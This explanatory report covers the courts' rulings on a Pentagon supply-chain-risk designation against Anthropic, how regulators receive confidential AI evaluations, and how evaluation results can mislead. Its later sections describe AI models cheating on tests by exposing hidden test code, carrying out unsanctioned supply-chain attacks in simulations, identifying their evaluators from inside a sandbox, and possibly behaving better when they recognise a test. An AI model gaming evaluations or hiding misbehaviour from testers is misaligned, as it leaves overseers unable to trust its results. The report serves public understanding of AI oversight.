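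The rest of his case concerned Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the risk had risen when the company insisted on its terms, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became hostile in the press, and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

The record contained little to support these claims. It did not explain, even in outline, how Anthropic could access a deployed model. Michael later said in a court declaration that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that account is right, the requirement is an operational concern, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier. The questioning of a military operation was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software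 vendor. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. A contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

Two senior officials, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Chief Information Officer, recommended the designation and attached the memorandum. The regulations required an assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, who did not write one. Michael explained that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but the Department had not changed the regulations. Nothing in the record shows that anyone checked his technical claims or asked Anthropic about them. The company first saw the memorandum after suing.

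In Hungary, the asylum office could not examine the security agency's opinion. Hegseth could examine Michael's memorandum, since Michael worked for him and it was only four pages long, but he had announced its conclusion three days before Michael wrote it.

### What the California court found

Judge Rita Lin gave Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for it on nearly all its claims in August. Her findings on the technology rest on declarations by two Anthropic executives. They said that a deployed Claude model is static, so it cannot drift. They also said that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or see the Department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model on prompts that imitate its real uses, and the Department decides whether to deploy it.

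This evidence came from an interested party, and no outside engineer confirmed it for the court. But the Department and its contractors run the systems on which Claude is deployed, so they were well placed to contradict it but did not. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

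The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model's behaviour to suit its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed, and that Anthropic's conduct in the dispute made this more likely.

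Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the designation, citing the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the lidar maker Hesai nine days earlier. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work. The risk of error was serious because the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. She saw no urgency that justified acting first, since the Department controlled when any new model would go into use and had time to ask. Secrecy did not justify the lack of notice either, because the government had put the entire record on the public docket.

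She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts such as sabotage and malicious code. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The government asked for the greatest deference to its prediction of risk, but even with that deference she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage.

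The procedural faults mattered too. Hegseth had told six congressional committees that less intrusive measures were unavailable but named none that he had considered. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic. The government answered that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supplied. The point is sensible, but Michael had not made it in the memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded firms.

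The judge concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Part of her evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March saying they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he had called the company an unacceptable threat. The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The judge set aside the designation and barred the agencies from carrying out the President's order, but left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

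### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit had already shown more sympathy for the Department. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending, The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a case database. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable".

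Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority was mainly concerned that Claude might refuse a task. Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In the majority's view, the Department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

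On this reasoning, Anthropic's lack of access to a deployed model no longer mattered. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, and held that the 2018 Act does not require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm commentary critical of the ruling, says that in Washington too the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had such access.

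Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and so covers only acts of the same kind, which is a standard way to read a general phrase after specific ones. The wording also supports the majority, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list.

On procedure, the majority accepted that the Department had to act quickly, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It found that the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a chance to contest them. It concluded that the lack of an earlier hearing had not prejudiced Anthropic, because the company did respond and its answers did not change the Secretary's findings. The majority also rejected the argument that a milder measure was available.

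The finding on prejudice is the weakest part of the ruling as these sources report it. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before the assessment existed, so he was less likely to change his mind than an official who had not yet decided. In *Hesai*, the same court had not excused the lack of an earlier reply, but the Department did at least reconsider Anthropic's case.

The finding of urgency is easier to defend, since an army at war has good reason not to wait for a weapon system to fail. Hegseth had, however, allowed the Department up to six months to stop using Claude, which counts against urgency. The majority was not persuaded by this continued use, describing the government's work with Anthropic as limited.

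On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a legally relevant harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, the Department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the Department considered essential.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the 2018 Act far too broadly. She wrote that Congress passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.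 According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is probably an error, since it contradicts her words as quoted by MeriTalk.

Henderson objects that a product with published limits differs from one that secretly fails, because a buyer who knows the limits can plan around them or buy something else. The majority in effect answers that the Department did not know the limits precisely, because the parties disagreed about what the contract covered and nobody can fully predict what a trained model will refuse. Henderson is more convincing on what Congress was worried about in 2018, and the majority on the practical problem, but it does not follow that a security designation was the right tool for that problem.

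### Why the courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's ruling because the statutes use different words, which explains much of the difference in outcome. A company that openly refuses to allow certain uses is hard to describe as an "adversary" subverting a system, but its refusal may be a way for a person to "manipulate" how a product works. Judges who agreed on every fact could therefore have reached different results on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

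The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed on the constitutional questions, because the same First and Fifth Amendments applied in both. Lin found no urgency and a punitive motive, while the D.C. Circuit majority found urgency and a contractual motive. The courts were considering partly different government actions. Lin reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, which were much broader than any worry about military software could justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, from the Department's own purchases and contractors. It also had the Department's reconsideration decision, and it took further written argument after consolidating Anthropic's second petition with the first.

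The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its usage policy by technical means. Lin treated the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce this way, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic could enforce it through training. Both may be right, because Anthropic cannot stop a deployed model from doing a forbidden task but can train the next one to refuse. Lin herself described training as one of the ways Anthropic controls Claude's behaviour.

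The known refusals are poor evidence that Claude Gov, the version made for national security customers, would refuse a lawful order in combat. Government lawyers in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the refusals cited by the D.C. Circuit had also been resolved. Such cases show that training can block a legitimate government task, but also that the supplier may remove the block when asked.

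The Department tests each model before deployment, so it could have offered better evidence by reporting how often Claude Gov refused lawful military tasks. Lin cited no such results, and the government gave her no evidence that its testing was inadequate. Such tests can catch frequent refusals but are less reliable at catching one that appears only in a situation nobody thought to try. That limitation was the best technical argument the government had left, but it applies to every supplier of such models, so it cannot by itself justify excluding one.

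Much of the remaining difference between the two rulings comes from how far each court deferred to the government. Lin asked whether anything in the record supported a fear of sabotage, and looked past the official reasons to the posts and emails. The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether the Department could reasonably worry that Claude would not perform, which takes much less evidence to show, and held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the more lenient approach. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when "a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The objection is that almost any supplier can disappoint a customer.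 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk.

### What remains in force

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the section 4713 designation in place, so contractors must still follow its restrictions on Anthropic products in covered work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Lin's permanent injunction covers the section 3252 designation and the wider federal ban. Anthropic can therefore sell Claude to civilian agencies that want it, while military contractors may have to trace and remove it from their products.

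On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, raising all its arguments again. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The case was still open in mid-November. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

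## How confidential AI evaluations reach regulators

Judge Lin's ruling cited no results from the Department of War's own tests of Claude. Other authorities do receive test results on AI models, mostly in confidence. These results usually come from the developer, which runs a safety evaluation on its own model. A government institute or an independent evaluator (a tester the developer does not control) may also test the model.

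Unlike GM or the Saudi pilots, a developer has often written the evaluation itself and knows more about the model than anyone in government. Confidentiality mostly keeps the evaluation from competitors and the public. The regulator is therefore most likely to lack information, and it matters a great deal whether it can demand more or run its own test.

### Reports and inspection powers in the European Union

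The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers than any other regime described in this section. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave in adversarial tests, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

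The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how it ran and scored its evaluations. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official can therefore read what the model did in a test as well as the developer's score, whereas Hungary's asylum office received nothing comparable in *GM*.

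Two exceptions could keep important findings out of the report. The developer has to attach an independent evaluator's report only as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. It must send the AI Office an unredacted text, unless national security laws that bind the developer require redactions. American companies train many of the leading models, and the US government now has a classified process for testing the models' cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore be forbidden to send the AI Office the results it would most like to see.

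Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but a court that reviews a decision two years later will want the file behind it, so officials should still count the data as needed after an inquiry ends. Under the Code, the public gets a summary of the model report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove commercially sensitive material and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

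The Commission can also receive warnings from outside the companies. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. Unlike the security opinion in *GM*, an alert must describe the facts and the reasons for concern, and it does not oblige the authority receiving it to act.

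Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can only ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued binding requests for information that month. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine should discourage lying, but the Commission still receives the developer's own account, and a developer can honestly report a test that missed something.

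Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It may do so if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It must first consult the board of member-state representatives. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to rely only on what others send it. However, the Act cannot guarantee that it has enough skilled people to use this power against a developer with thousands of engineers.

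### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models more openly than most government bodies. No statute lets it demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Developers give it access by agreement and can withdraw it, so the Institute has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

A December 2026 report shows how much AISI can still disclose. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from an American security firm and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the body that had overseen Huawei's testing centre. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took control of the network's research domain in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol,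 failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI named the models and spent much of its report on reasons to read the results cautiously. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than the testers intended. A reader who saw only the conclusion that AI can break into a hardened network would miss these caveats. The NCSC used the report to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

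AISI chooses in each case whether to publish on this scale. Its work on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, reached the public partly through the developer. Before releasing the model in June 2026, Anthropic had AISI, the US government and several private organisations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) pools their results and reports that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards. Readers cannot tell which tester tried what, or whether any had reservations.

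No statute obliges AISI to give its unpublished findings to a British regulator, so the regulator would have to ask for them. Even with the findings, it would have no AI-specific power to repeat the test on an unreleased model.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and, according to MeriTalk, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

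By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers could measure what the underlying model can do. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. But the center cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or act on a finding. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements".

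In June 2026 President Trump added a second route, through the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance.

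Officials will share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous enough to cover but not which test the model failed or how badly. Australia's argument for keeping its clearance thresholds secret applies here too, because a developer could tune a model to a known threshold. The argument is weak while coverage mainly brings an invitation to cooperate. If coverage began to carry legal burdens, the argument would be stronger, but developers would also have a greater need to know the test.

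The framework for carrying out the order is unpublished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk, and requires detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Various officials, rather than one office, carry out the review. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the White House did not let attendees photograph the final text, so participants were relying partly on memory for the rules they had agreed to follow.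 The same article reported that the text contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

The NSA has a key role in the programme, and its deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part, so the public cannot tell whether a given model was reviewed or what the reviewers found.

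CAISI used to make up for some of this by publishing reports. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause them while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress began asking about the pause in August. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that by November the center still was not publishing and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Nobody has shown that an evaluation was changed, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the reports are unpublished. Others expect the center to gain prominence and money. Its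 budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It relies on the companies to check themselves, an approach Trump called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits, third-party evaluations and a team that checks the controls. An audit may well find serious problems, but the accord is not a law, so a company that ignored its auditor would break only a voluntary commitment.

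In October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call on developers to share information on lost control of AI agents, including near misses, with CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The practices themselves add no legal duty to report.

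A statement of 2 December 2026 illustrates what agencies tell the public when they do speak. AI companies had told the government of discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Withholding the names keeps them from attackers, but a bank cannot tell from the statement whether its own systems are affected.

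In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without asking their developers, by posing as an ordinary user. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), once the testers got around the safeguards, all four gave information that outside experts judged usable in an attack. GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose which model had produced which plan. Any public body can use this method on a product already on sale, but not on an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. To test those, the American government still depends on the developer's consent.

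### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026

Despite voluntary testing, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step against Anthropic. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those inside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

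Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department does not publish these letters and has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to a commercial AI model worldwide was unprecedented.

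Reports suggest that the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. News Times (2026), relaying Bloomberg, found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic thought the real cause was a jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to a finding by researchers at Amazon, so a private company probably ran the original test.

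According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, Anthropic said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government had published nothing to check its description against. The order's terms also fit the jailbreak poorly, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

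The suspension was therefore based on a public body's non-public judgment, though it is unclear whether the government had tested the model to reach it. According to teiss, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment. If so, one part of the government cleared the model and another restricted it three days after launch. CAISI is part of the department that Lutnick runs, yet neither its findings nor any reason for departing from them became public.

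On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard. These would be sensible questions for any regulator to ask itself before signing an order. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

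Lutnick eased the order in late June, letting an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing the department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. The models had been offline for 18 days. The suspension had both started and ended because of an unpublished assessment, so other developers learned little about what would prompt a similar letter or how to get one lifted.

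### What American states require

State laws impose legal duties on developers, whereas the federal framework relies on consent. These are mostly duties to report, and officials have little means of checking the reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any role third-party evaluators played.

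Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These submissions are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years, which makes a later check possible. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

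SB 53 does not require independent audits or give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models. Two other 2025 California bills addressed this lack of outside scrutiny. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Registration would help a regulator assess the auditor who wrote a report, which matters more when the report is secret.

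New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety approach, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Financial regulators are used to examining confidential records at the companies they supervise, so the office may scrutinize what developers submit more closely than an emergency-planning agency would.

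The regimes differ most in what an official can do after reading a report that seems incomplete.

| Regime | What officials can see | Power to test the model | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Model reports, documents on demand, alerts from the scientific panel | Yes, including access to source code | Summaries, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| United Kingdom | Models that developers volunteer | By agreement before release | Reports that AISI chooses to publish |
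| United States, federal | Models that developers volunteer, some in classified settings | By agreement before release; covertly once on sale, as GAO did | No CAISI reports since June 2026; the testing framework is unpublished |
| California | Summaries of internal risk assessments, incident reports | None under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports with redactions, an annual summary from 2027 |
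| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Oversight of developers by a new state office | Developers' published safety approach |

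## How a regulator can verify an AI evaluation it may not publish

A regulator may act on a single sentence of a confidential AI safety evaluation, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help". Because the regulator cannot publish the evaluation, its own staff must find the mistakes that outside experts might otherwise catch. To do that, they need to know how testers reach such a conclusion and which checks could expose an error.

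### How testers reach a one-line conclusion

Testers first choose tasks, for example a hundred software flaws for the model to exploit. They then set up the test, deciding what tools the model gets, whether it can reach the internet and whether its safeguards are on. Next they try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a model with poor instructions may fail at something it could do. They score each attempt and compare the overall result with a threshold for what counts as dangerous. A choice at any of these stages can change the conclusion without being mentioned in it.

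Tasks can be faulty even when experts recommend them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using a popular coding test because it was "contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on some of its problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, in which a model adds a feature to a real software project and hidden tests check the result. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

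OpenAI then audited the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. Software engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

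The faults distort scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lax or because it had seen the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI uses test results in its deployment and safety decisions, so errors like these can affect those decisions as well as model rankings.

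An evaluation's result depends as much on the effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability as on the tasks. Standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A model that failed a task may therefore have reached the limit before it could finish. A regulator should ask what the limit was and whether the success rate was still rising when the testers stopped.

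In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. A regulator's conclusion from such a result also depends on whether the safeguards were on. Evaluators often test models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI did. For cyber tests in July, AISI had the developers' filters switched off and gave the models access to the open internet, a combination it said does not reflect how the public gets them. A regulator worried about model theft needs results from tests without filters, because a thief may be able to remove them. For a decision about public release, it also needs to know what an ordinary user could get the model to do with the filters on.

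### One set of runs and three scores

Scoring decided the result of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task would take a person, so a horizon of 11 hours describes the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish much faster, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

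GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the four attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this choice can change it substantially.

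No law requires a regulator to approve models with a time horizon above 16 hours before their release, but METR's estimates show what would happen if one did.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
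| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

OpenAI could truthfully tell the regulator that an independent evaluator's standard method put the model below the limit, while a critic could truthfully say that the same runs put it more than 16 times above. Even the lowest estimate is inconclusive, because its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. The intervals are wide partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long ones.

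None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what a model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. A regulator worried about hacking might regard the cheating as the most relevant result, since finding a way into a hidden test is a kind of break-in. Lawmakers could write a scoring rule into the threshold so that no one could choose the rule after seeing the results, but they would still have to decide what the threshold is meant to measure.

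METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and did not reach the level that OpenAI defines as critical for AI self-improvement in its own safety rules. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be sound, but a regulator who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that it relies partly on the developer's figures.

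GPT-5.6 Sol was not an isolated case. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the clues that reveal a test are difficult to remove. AISI took countermeasures before it put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

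The problem is worst for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its users. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its main disagreement was about how sensitive the tests were. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have made them less sensitive. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

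A clean result is therefore ambiguous. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI caught it, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So a regulator cannot treat a falling rate of bad behaviour as proof of improvement unless it knows how the developer trained the model between tests.

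### Reading the full report and what lies behind it

The quickest check is to read the whole evaluation, which takes an expert a few days and shows the regulator the conditions and caveats that the conclusion leaves out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Reading can reveal weak arguments, but not whether the report describes its evidence accurately.

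METR found such a misdescription when it examined the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees and reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

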